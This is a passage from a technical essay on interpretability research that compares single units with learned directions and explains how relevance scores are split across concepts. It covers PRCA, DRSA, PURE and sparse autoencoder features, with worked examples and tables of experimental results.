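The gap between units and K-means directions also appeared in a control network with random weights, which limits what these results can prove. K-means groups similar activation vectors, and similar images can produce similar vectors even in an untrained network. Training did change what each direction's top images had in common, from low-level properties such as colour towards the class of the object. But a direction's top images can look alike even if training stored no concept there.

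*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024; revised March 2026) provides the most direct evidence from people. The team recruited 481 people for three online experiments, and 392 passed the attention checks and other criteria. Each participant judged images for either units or learned directions. In each of 40 trials, nine images on the right strongly activated the unit or direction, and nine on the left did not. The participant chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

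Colin and colleagues paired each unit with one learned direction to make the comparison fair. They took the 300 images that activated the unit most and recorded the whole layer's activations on them. They then extracted ten directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites the activations as sums of a few directions without negative entries. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. They did this for 80 units in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, an older image classifier.

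The first experiment had a flaw. If all the images on the left were monkeys, for example, people could answer correctly by picking the image that wasn't a monkey. In the other two experiments, the images on the left came from the same or related categories as those on the right. Colin and colleagues say this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with units | Correct with learned directions |
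|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II (related categories) | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III (related categories) | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with learned directions every time. If they guessed whenever they saw no pattern, they recognised the pattern in about 52 per cent of trials with units and 70 per cent with learned directions in the second experiment. By this estimate, many units have a recognisable pattern.

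The gap was larger in deeper layers. Accuracy with learned directions rose with depth (correlation 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16). For single units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for a growing gap is stronger in ResNet50 than in VGG16, where the two correlations are closer.

### How testing only units hid a difference between two networks

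ResNet50 and VGG16 are about equally interpretable when judged by their units, at 76.2 and 77.1 per cent. An earlier automated comparison of units also put VGG16 slightly ahead. But ResNet50 is more interpretable when judged by learned directions, at 85.1 per cent compared with 81.5 per cent for VGG16.

Colin and colleagues explain this by how widely each network spreads its patterns. They scored each learned direction from 0, if it is spread evenly over the whole layer, to 1, if it lies along a single unit's axis. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over about 195 units would score 0.40, and one spread over about 166 would score 0.45, though directions with a few large entries and many small ones could get the same scores. ResNet50's patterns are therefore harder to recognise one unit at a time, and a test that uses only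 single units underestimates how interpretable the network is.

They also take the lower alignment as a sign of greater superposition, but it only shows that the directions combine more units. In the earlier two-unit layer with concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both directions have an alignment of 0, although the layer has no superposition.

The experiments tested one way of learning directions, and other methods may do less well. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examined SAEs for image models in 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset. The study used a language model to infer which concept an SAE feature represents from captions of image patches and the feature's activations on them, and then to predict the feature's activations on other images from that concept. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations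 ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the SAEs captured 89 to 99 per cent of the variance in the image models' activations.

These scores did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity. Some may be low because the captions left out important details. The comparison with human judgements covered only two SAE features and 14 images, and gave a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The scores cover only SAE features, so we can't tell whether units would have done better or worse. But they are a reason not to assume that a direction is interpretable just because an SAE learned it.

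### Better than random, worse than learned

Units did better than random directions in experiments by Bau and Zhou and their colleagues, which is evidence that units are not arbitrary. This does not make them the best available directions, since learned directions have beaten them. Colin and colleagues suggest that, under superposition, interpreting single units may be no more principled than interpreting arbitrary directions, but their experiments did not include random directions.

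Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a layer has 256 units and spreads a concept evenly over four of them. The concept's direction then has a cosine of 0.5 with each of those four units' axes, but typically only about 0.06 with a random direction. Each of the four units therefore tracks the concept much better than a random direction does, though the concept's own direction, with a cosine of 1, tracks it better still.

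How widely concepts are spread also varies within a network. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers that could each use only a few neurons to detect more than 100 features in seven language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many features needed a combination of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties of a text, such as whether it is Python code, although Gurnee and colleagues could not conclusively show that a neuron has only one meaning. A result from one layer is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same model.

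Being able to interpret a unit is not evidence that it affects the output. A unit might respond to every dog and nothing else, but if its outgoing weights are zero, its relevance score is zero and removing it does not change the output.

Colin and colleagues checked whether their units and learned directions mattered to the networks' decisions, using a score based on gradient times activation. In ResNet50 they found no significant difference between the scores for units and directions, and in VGG16 the directions scored slightly higher. This makes it unlikely that people found the learned directions clearer only because those directions were irrelevant to the output. But they only compared relevance scores, and did not remove the directions to see whether the outputs changed accordingly.

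## What does a unit's score report when several concepts share the unit?

A unit that several concepts share still gets only one relevance score per input. We can see what contributes to that score by splitting the activation vector into its concepts before scoring.

### A table of concepts and units

In a linear representation, let z_i be the strength of concept i, d_i its direction, and d_ij the entry of that direction for unit j. Concept i then adds z_i d_ij to the activation of unit j. Multiplying by the unit's sensitivity c_j gives the part of the output that concept i contributes through unit j:

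contribution of concept i through unit j = z_i × d_ij × c_j

These contributions form a table with one row per concept and one column per unit. Column j adds up to a_j × c_j, which is unit j's relevance score. Row i adds up to z_i (d_i·c), which serves as a relevance score for concept i. Both sets of scores have the same total, a·c.

Take two concepts of strength 5, with directions d_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and d_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), and let c = (1, 1). The activation vector is (0, 8), and the table looks like this:

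| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Concept's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Concept 2 | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit's score | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Unit 1 gets a score of 0, the same as an unused unit, although both concepts use it. Removing concept 2 from the input would raise the unit's score to 3, and removing concept 1 instead would lower it to −3. The score of 0 is still causally accurate for zero ablation, because the unit's activation is already 0 and setting it to 0 changes nothing. Activation patching, however, does change the output. Unit 1 has an activation of 3 on an input that contains only concept 1, and copying that value into the unit on the present input raises the output from 8 to 11.

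Unit 2's score is misleading in another way. Each concept supplies half of it, but concept 1 contributes 7 of the output's total of 8 and concept 2 contributes only 1. This is because concept 2's negative contribution through unit 1 cancels most of its positive contribution through unit 2.

All entries in a column contain the same sensitivity, so concepts cancel within a unit only if one raises its activation and another lowers it. A ReLU limits this cancellation because unit 1 would output 0 instead of −3 on an input with only concept 2, although one concept could still reduce the activation that another causes. Values can be negative in the residual stream, in MLP outputs, and in the MLP activations of models such as Llama 3, where each activation is the product of two numbers.

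A concept's contributions through different units can also cancel. If a concept contributes 3 through one unit and −3 through another, its score is 0, even though zeroing either unit would change the output by 3.

Neither set of scores determines the other. A single concept of strength 8 acting on unit 2 alone would also give unit scores of 0 and 8. If each concept had a unit to itself, the concepts would still score 7 and 1, but the units would score 7 and 1 instead of 0 and 8. The two sets of scores leave more of the table undetermined as it grows. With 1,000 units and 20 active concepts, the table has 20,000 entries, but the scores together supply only 1,019 independent numbers.

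Filling in the table requires knowing the concepts' directions, and more than one set of directions may fit the same activations. The table also treats the sensitivities, c, as fixed, but removing a concept can change them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to tell when this happens. In a network of ReLU units, each later unit is either on or off, and activation vectors that turn on the same later units lie in the same region, called a polytope. Within a polytope, the rest of the network is a linear function plus a constant, so c stays the same and removing a concept lowers the output by exactly that concept's score. If the removal moves the activation vector into another polytope, the table gives only an approximation.

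Black and colleagues show that crossing these boundaries can change a network's output. They scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, and the image classifier labeled the picture a cheetah. They argue that a region of activation space can have a single meaning when a direction does not.

### How concepts interfere

The two directions in the example are not at right angles, since their dot product is 0.28. If we estimate the strength of concept 1 by taking the dot product of d_1 with the activation vector, we get 6.4 instead of 5. The extra 1.4 is interference from concept 2.

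Elhage and colleagues worked out what interference costs a network. Their toy network compresses a list of features into fewer numbers by multiplying it by a matrix W, whose column W_i is the direction of feature i. It then tries to reconstruct the list with the same matrix transposed, a bias and a ReLU. Without the ReLU, the training loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

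where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum penalises the network for features it fails to represent, and the second penalises every pair of directions that are not at right angles. Under this loss, the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

When only one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another feature's direction, the reconstruction of the absent feature is negative before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, so the interference causes no error. A negative bias can remove small positive interference in the same way, by pushing it below zero. When several features are active, their interference adds up and also distorts the features that are present.

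The extreme case is a single unit that stores two features in opposite directions, +1 and −1. The network can recover either feature when it is present alone, but when both are present at equal strength, the activation is 0 and the network can recover neither. Unit 1 in the earlier example is also at 0, but the next layer could still compute that both concepts have strength 5, because unit 2 carries the missing information. A shared unit can therefore have a score of 0 whether the layer has lost the concepts or kept them.

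Interference may not be random, so averaging over many inputs may not remove it. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) designed interventions from interference patterns shared by two small language models. These interventions shifted the behaviour of larger models in predictable ways, including a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. If interference were pure noise, patterns from small models would not help predict how interventions affect large ones.

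### The case for scores on a single input

Attribution methods compute a relevance score on one input, and a polysemantic unit may be active on that input because of only one concept. The column of the table then has only one non-zero entry, and the unit's score is exactly what that concept contributes through the unit. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron in an image classifier that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. On a photograph of a dog with no pole, the neuron's score comes entirely from the dog's nose, regardless of what the neuron does on other photographs.

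The theory of superposition strengthens this defence. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues packed features together when they were rarely active, and rare features seldom occur together in one input. Suppose four concepts share a unit and each is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs. Of the inputs that contain at least one of these concepts, only 1.5 per cent contain two or more.

Four concepts could plausibly share a unit. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the history of the two ideas, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. The true average may be higher, since this figure includes only the patterns that someone could identify.

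The sensitivity can also resolve ambiguity in the activation. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that represents cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that represents dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron can detect cars by firing only when A and B are both active. Suppose A and B each have an activation of 1 when they respond, and the car neuron outputs whatever part of their sum exceeds 1.5. On a picture of a cat, A is active but the car neuron is off, so its gradient with respect to A is zero and A gets no relevance for "car". On a picture of a car, both A and B get a positive score. A's gradient-based score for "car" is therefore positive only when B is active too, which usually means the picture contains a wheel.

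On this view, the objection that a unit has many meanings applies to general statements about the unit, such as "neuron A is a cat-ear neuron", but not to its score on a particular picture.

### What averaging adds to the problem

Researchers often want general statements, though, so they average scores over many inputs. To find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues average each neuron's score over 300 pairs of sentences and keep the neurons with the highest averages.

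A unit's average score can be ambiguous even when its score on each input is not. If a unit scores 4 on half of the inputs because of concept A and −4 on the other half because of concept B, its average is 0, and it drops out of the ranking even though it matters on every input. If both concepts gave it a score of 4, it would stay in the ranking, but the average would not show that there were two concepts.

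How much this matters depends on the dataset. Each of Arora and colleagues' four sets of sentences follows a single template, such as "The secretaries near the cars", so a neuron that scores high probably does so for similar reasons throughout. In a collection of ordinary web text, a neuron may score high for different reasons in different passages. Arora and colleagues note that the units in a circuit and the connections between them may depend on the input.

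One remedy is to ignore the sign of each score. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) scored the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, took the absolute value of each score, and kept the five highest in each layer for each prompt. They then looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together. This prevents a score of 4 on one prompt from cancelling a score of −4 on another. But two concepts that contribute 3 and −3 on the same prompt still give a score of 0, because their contributions are added before the absolute value is taken.

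Using separate prompts keeps the different cases where a neuron matters distinct. The grouping step partly undoes this because the algorithm puts each neuron in only one group at any one setting. Shilov and colleagues consider this a limitation, since a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. They reduce it by pooling the groups from six settings, which allows some overlap.

Some units may also be less polysemantic than they look. Shilov and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If so, an average over those patterns would describe one broad concept, as with the earlier cutlery neuron.

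### Splitting a unit by activation range

If a shared unit is active for one reason at a time, we should be able to work out which reason applies to a given input. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using only the size of the activation. They used texts with one label each, such as news articles labelled world, sports, business or science. For each coordinate and label, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the activations and assigned all values within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean to that label.

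To test these ranges, they tried to make language models fail on one class of text without affecting the others. They selected the half of all coordinates in GPT-2, and the 30 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B, with the largest average activations on the target class. They then compared always setting these coordinates to zero with doing so only when the activation fell within the target class's range. The figures below are losses of accuracy in percentage points.

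| Model and texts | Whole units: target class | Whole units: other classes | Ranges: target class | Ranges: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

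Using ranges did about as much damage to the target class as zeroing whole units, but less to the other classes and to Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when Haider and colleagues used the news ranges and to 12.8 when they zeroed whole units.

Part of this advantage follows from the design. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of the mean covers about 99 per cent of a bell-shaped distribution, so the two conditions zero nearly the same activations on texts of the target class. On other texts, the range condition cannot zero more activations than the other condition and may zero fewer. The experiment therefore mainly measures how far the classes' ranges overlap, and for Llama they overlap a great deal. On the emotion texts, 42 per cent of the pairs of classes compared overlapped by more than 75 per cent,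 and only 4 per cent overlapped by less than 25 per cent. Using ranges helped Llama's non-target classes least on these texts and most on the encyclopedia topics, where high overlap was least common.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own range, at least for Llama. The results for BERT, an older model that Haider and colleagues had trained further on each task, fit the idea better. On the encyclopedia topics, 86 per cent of BERT's comparisons had an overlap below 25 per cent. Haider and colleagues accept that their method can't completely separate the concepts in a polysemantic unit.

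The choice of units also weakens the evidence. The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a transformer layer's output vector, which in GPT-2 and Llama is the residual stream. Rotating the stream would produce different coordinates with different ranges. And because the ranking uses average activation size, an outlier coordinate that is large on every text counts as important for every class, even if it is unrelated to them.

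Many small, independent contributions add up to a bell-shaped distribution, so a bell shape doesn't show that one concept drives the unit. The near-normal curves that Haider and colleagues found for almost all coordinates could come from dozens of concepts acting at once.

A range also can't separate concepts that produce the same activation, such as the cat and car in the earlier example. To tell pictures of them apart, we have to look at what caused the activation.

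### Splitting a unit by what drives it

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) treats a single unit's activation as the output and uses gradient times activation to compute relevance scores for the units in the layer below. If the unit responds to dogs through one set of lower units and to mazes through another, pictures of dogs and pictures of mazes will produce different lists of scores.

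For each unit in the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers, Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and computed one of these lists for each image. They then used K-means to divide each unit's lists into groups, usually two. Each group becomes a "virtual" unit with its own example images, and a new image goes to the group whose centre is nearest to its list.

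One unit's top images divided into lipstick and wild boar, and another's into printed letters and orcas. To test the method more broadly, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the unit and compared the crops using CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Crops within the method's groups were more alike, and crops from different groups less alike, than when the images were grouped by the whole layer's activations. The results came close to those from grouping the crops by appearance with DINOv2, a separate vision network.

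Relevance scores probably work better than activations for the lower units because activations reflect everything in the picture. One unit responds to vegetation on the horizon, and its images were far apart in activations when they also contained different aeroplanes or boats. Those objects had little effect on the relevance scores because they didn't drive the unit.

Dreyer and colleagues also estimated how many units need splitting. When they divided each ResNet-50 unit's crops into two groups by CLIP similarity, a few hundred of the 2,048 units improved markedly, and they judged most of the others to be fairly monosemantic. CLIP similarity is an imperfect measure of whether a unit is monosemantic. For example, one unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the unit may be detecting the same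 thing in both.

A similar approach may work for language models. Shilov and colleagues report that Curt Tigges and others characterised neurons in a Qwen model by their subcircuits and obtained short descriptions that predict when the neurons activate strongly.

PURE supports the defence of single-input scores in the cases it covers. When an image activates a unit very strongly, the activation often has one identifiable cause, which we can find without changing the network or learning a new set of directions. But the 100 strongest activations are a favourable sample. A unit that mixes several weak concepts at moderate activation could have a substantial relevance score on thousands of images that the analysis leaves out. Haider and colleagues used the activations on all their texts, not just the strongest, and found much more overlap, although their models and type of unit were also different.

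The method also assigns each image to one group. In the earlier street scene, where a cat contributes 1 to the shared unit and a car contributes 2, the nearest group would probably be "car". All 3 points of relevance would then go to the car.

### When several concepts are active in the unit

A unit's score equals one concept's contribution only if the other entries in its column are zero or cancel out. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how many concepts share the unit and how often they occur together.

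In the earlier calculation, concepts occur together much more often when more of them share the unit. If 100 concepts share it, and each is still present on only 1 per cent of inputs, then 42 per cent of the inputs that contain any of them contain at least two, so the unit is often active for more than one reason.

In a layer where each concept's direction involves all the units, the problem arises on almost every input. Suppose 20 concepts of equal strength are active, and each raises some units and lowers others at random. A unit's activation is then typically the square root of 20, or about 4.5, times as large as one concept's contribution. That contribution is therefore only about a fifth of the unit's typical score, so we can learn little about any single concept from the score.

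The argument from rarity also applies only to superposition. Coordinates of the residual stream can be polysemantic without superposition, in which case even very common concepts share them. Such concepts can occur together, as in a sentence that is in English, in the past tense and about money. The argument is much more convincing for neurons after a nonlinearity, especially those that represent only a few rare concepts.

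The data of Haider and colleagues includes texts with mixed subjects, even though each text has only one label. They looked at science and technology articles that gave different activations on one coordinate in Llama. Articles near the middle of the range were about computer chips. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and one near the lower end was about mice genetically altered to run long distances. This is weak evidence, because a language model identified the themes from ten articles at each point, but it suggests that the mix of subjects changes gradually along the range instead of switching from one subject to another.

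Even the car detector fails when the wrong concepts appear together. A picture of a cat beside a dumbbell activates both A and B, so the car neuron fires although there is no car. A and B get the same scores as they would on a picture of a car, and those scores correctly describe how the network reached its mistaken output. They would be wrong only if someone took them to measure how much a wheel contributed to the output.

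Editing the input can sometimes separate the concepts. If painting over the cat in the street scene lowers the unit's score from 3 to 2, and the sensitivity stays the same, the cat contributed 1. This is much harder for a concept such as the past tense, because rewriting the sentence in the present also changes other things. Splitting the unit's score then requires an estimate of the concept's direction.

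## How is relevance assigned to a direction instead of a unit?

Like a unit's relevance score, a concept's score has two parts: how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector, and how much the output changes when the vector moves along the concept's direction. The activations and sensitivities come from the network, but researchers have to find the direction. Some search for directions with high relevance, some train an SAE to find directions, and others start from examples of a concept they have already chosen.

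### The most relevant direction

Chormai and colleagues score subspaces, which are groups of directions at right angles to each other. To do this, they divide the rotated coordinates inside their virtual layer into groups. Let U_k be the matrix whose columns are the directions in group k. Then U_k^T a lists the activation vector's coordinates in that group, and U_k^T c lists the sensitivities. The group's score is the dot product of the two lists:

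score of subspace k = (U_k^T a)·(U_k^T c)

For a single direction, this is the earlier formula (u·a)(u·c). For several directions, it is the sum of their scores.

To choose a subspace, Chormai and colleagues use principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which finds the directions with the highest average score over a set of inputs. The average score of a direction u is u^T E[ac^T] u, where E stands for the average and ac^T is the table of all products a_i c_j. Adding the table's transpose doubles every direction's score, so the ranking stays the same, and it makes the table symmetric. The best direction is then the leading eigenvector, the direction that the table stretches most, of

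E[ac^T + ca^T]

For the single input a = (3, 1) with c = (1, 1), this matrix has the rows (6, 4) and (4, 2). Halving its two eigenvalues gives 4.24 and −0.24, which we found earlier to be the highest and lowest scores that any direction can have.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the special case where c equals a, so it finds directions with large activations whether or not the output depends on them. Suppose a is (10, 1) on half the inputs and (−10, 1) on the other half, and c is always (0, 1). PCA picks the first axis, which has no effect on the output, while PRCA picks the second.

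Chormai and colleagues measured how much relevance one direction can hold in a layer of VGG16 with 512 channels. With LRP, the whole layer had an average total of 11.47. The most relevant channel had 0.97, the first PCA direction had 1.81, and a random direction had 0.02, about 1/512 of the total. The first PRCA direction had 13.63, more than the whole layer, so the 511 directions at right angles to it must have added up to about −2.2. With Shapley values the excess was larger, with 44.69 for the first PRCA direction and 17.22 for the whole layer. A PRCA score is therefore not an ordinary share of the total, and the calculation does not require the direction to represent a concept.

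### Testing directions by removing pixels

The virtual layer can also produce a heatmap for one direction. LRP passes the output's relevance back to the rotated coordinates, keeps only the part that belongs to the chosen direction, and passes it on to the pixels.

Chormai and colleagues tested these heatmaps by patch-flipping. They removed 16×16-pixel patches from an image, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output as patches are removed. A lower score is better because it means the output fell sooner.

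Each class had its own direction, learned from 500 training images and tested on other images. The classes were 50 ImageNet classes for VGG16 and NFNet-F0, a newer image classifier, and seven types of scene for ResNet18. The VGG16 figures below are for the weights distributed with TorchVision, a software library.

| Source of the heatmap | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
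|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant feature map (channel) | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.29 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

PRCA beat the best channel by a wide margin on VGG16 and NFNet-F0. On ResNet18, the best channel, PCA and PRCA differed by no more than the error bar, and only the random direction was clearly worse. PCA also came close to PRCA on VGG16 with Shapley values.

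On VGG16 with LRP, the PRCA heatmap did better than the heatmap of the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that negative contributions in the full heatmap hide some mildly relevant parts of the image. The other three columns don't show this advantage.

Some of PRCA's lead over single channels is unsurprising, because PRCA can adjust 512 numbers to choose its one dimension, while the single-channel method can only pick one of 512 channels. The VGG16 layer comes after a ReLU, so its channels form a privileged basis, but the result suggests that one channel is still too little to capture what the network uses to recognise a class.

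Patch-flipping removes pixels, which alters the activation vector along many directions at once, so the drop in the output doesn't measure the effect of removing only the direction that produced the heatmap. The test also ignores the size of that direction's score, because doubling the score would double every value in the heatmap and leave the order of the patches unchanged. A good result is evidence that the direction responds to parts of the image that matter, but not that the output would fall by 13.63 without it. Checking that would require setting the direction's coordinate to zero inside the network, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did with single filters.

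### Splitting relevance between several subspaces

A class may depend on several things in an image, and a single direction would lump them together. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), also by Chormai and colleagues, looks for a way to divide the layer into several subspaces so that each is strongly relevant to some inputs.

DRSA first sets negative scores to zero. For each subspace, it takes the root mean square of the scores over all inputs, which favours a few high scores over many moderate ones. It then combines the subspaces by averaging the square roots of these values and squaring the result, which penalises leaving one subspace with a very low value.

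Suppose there are two subspaces and two inputs, and each input has a total relevance of 4. DRSA's objective is 2.83 if the first subspace gets all of the first input's relevance and the second subspace gets all of the second input's. It is 2 if each input's relevance is split evenly between the subspaces, and 1 if one subspace gets all the relevance from both inputs. DRSA maximizes this objective, so it selects the first division.

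The algorithm starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step, because no formula gives the best division directly. Chormai and colleagues kept the best of three runs. For the class "basketball", they found four subspaces whose heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

The test of DRSA used a version of patch-flipping in which patches are chosen separately for each of four subspaces, then removed together. One comparison method grouped the channels by the concept labels that *Network Dissection* gives them. Another ran the same search as DRSA but with the activation vector a in place of the context vector c, so it ignored what the output responds to.

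| Four subspaces | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Channels grouped by label | 3.36 | 3.30 | not tested | not tested |
| DRSA with a in place of c | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.20 | ±0.25 | ±0.08 | ±0.40 |

DRSA had the lowest score or tied for it in every column. But on VGG16 with LRP, a single heatmap of the whole layer scored 5.97 and random subspaces scored 4.07, so about 60 per cent of DRSA's improvement over the single heatmap required no learning. Taking the output's sensitivities into account changed the score by more than the error bar only on VGG16 with LRP.

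The labelled channels did better than random subspaces with LRP and worse with Shapley values. The 512 channels shared 114 labels, so each label covered four to five channels on average, while each random subspace had 128 dimensions. Because the groups differed so much in size, the results are not a clean comparison of units with directions.

Chormai and colleagues also used DRSA in a way that does depend on the size of the scores. Watermarks in Chinese characters make VGG16 more likely to classify an image as a carton, and one of the four subspaces for "carton" responded strongly to them. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the images from four similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting that subspace's score from the "carton" output recovered 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 from retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images.

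Here, the score was an approximate measure of the watermark's contribution, because the subspace also contained other contributions, especially negative ones. Chormai and colleagues therefore subtracted only the amount by which the score exceeded its average for cartons.

### Direction scores that still depend on the units

Variants of LRP that treat positive and negative contributions differently can make a direction's score depend on the coordinates, and Shapley values cause a similar problem. In both cases, Chormai and colleagues get c from the scores of the original units, so any dependence on those units carries over to the direction's score.

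For the output a_1 − a_2 with a = (3, 1), moving along the direction (1, 1) raises both activations equally and leaves the output at 2, so this direction should get no relevance. A variant of LRP that doubles positive weights gives the units 2.4 and −0.4, which makes c = (0.8, −0.4). The formula then gives the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, a score of 0.8. If we applied the same variant to the rotated coordinates, the direction would get 0.

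The VGG16 results with LRP avoid this problem because Chormai and colleagues gave positive weights no extra influence in the layers above the one they rotated. In a ReLU network, this plain form of LRP gives the same c as the gradient. On NFNet-F0, however, they gave positive weights extra influence in every layer.

Shapley values depend on the units because they measure the effect of removing whole units. In the earlier example, where the output is the smaller of two activations and a = (3, 1), removing either unit reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each unit therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, and c is about (0.17, 0.5). After a 45-degree rotation, the formula gives scores of 1.33 and −0.33. Removing the rotated coordinates instead of the units would give Shapley values of 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, but they differ because the formula still uses the effects of removing the original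 units. With gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero, the formula gives the same scores as recalculating in the rotated coordinates.

### SAE features and the error term

A rotation has only as many directions as the layer has dimensions, so it can't give every concept its own direction in a layer with superposition. An SAE can, because its dictionary is larger and its directions may overlap. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. An SAE rewrites the activation vector as

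a = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + b + ε

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, and v_i is its decoder direction, a vector of length 1. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. With c as the gradient, the score of a feature is

score of feature i = f_i × (v_i·c)

The error's score is ε·c. The scores of the features and the error, plus b·c, add up to a·c, which is also the total of the unit scores. This holds even if the feature directions are not at right angles, because the SAE splits the activation vector itself into parts.

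Suppose a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1), and the SAE has two active features, one of strength 2 along (1, 0) and one of strength 1 along (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero, the reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). The relevance scores are 2 and 1.4 for the features and 0.6 for the error, which add up to 4.

The formula for a rotated axis would give the second feature's direction a score of 3.64 instead of 1.4. The activation vector's dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6, although the feature's strength is only 1, because the dot product also includes the overlap with the first feature and the error. The score of 1.4 corresponds to removing the feature, which subtracts (0.6, 0.8) from the activation vector, and 3.64 corresponds to setting the rotated coordinate to zero, which subtracts 2.6 times as much.

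To compute a feature's score, the program has to hold the error fixed. If it recalculated the error every time a feature changed, the error would exactly cancel the change, so the activation vector would stay the same and every feature would have a gradient of zero.

Marks and colleagues often compare two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure how much more likely the model is to predict "are" than "is". For these pairs, they multiply the gradient by the feature's change in activation between the two inputs. They checked the scores on 30 inputs against the exact effect of changing one feature or error at a time. Unlike patch-flipping, this test changes the same features and errors that were scored. The plain gradient was usually accurate, but it underestimated the effects in the first MLP and in the early residual stream. Averaging the gradient over ten points between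 the two inputs gave much better estimates.

The errors in these SAEs accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. Even a small error can have a large relevance score. In the small example, the error accounts for 2 per cent of the activation vector's squared length but 15 per cent of the relevance. If a and c are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.1, an error with 1 per cent of the squared length can have as much relevance as the whole layer.

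Measurements on Pythia-70M support the distinction between variance and relevance. Marks and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They compared this with the damage from setting the same activations to zero. In one MLP, the SAE captured 99 per cent of the variance and avoided 88 per cent of the damage caused by zeroing. In one attention layer, the SAE captured only 83 per cent of the variance but avoided 95 per cent of the damage.

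Leaving the error out would therefore hide part of what the model uses. Keeping it makes the total correct, but the error is a vector with as many dimensions as the layer, and its single score doesn't show which concepts are in it.

The features were easier to understand than single coordinates. Raters with a background in machine learning gave random features an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100, compared with 32.6 for random "neurons". For the features and neurons with the largest effects in a grammatical task, the averages were 62.3 and 30.2. But Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate, and their sparse autoencoders cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, where the basis is not privileged, so the ratings don't show how features compare with neurons after a nonlinearity.

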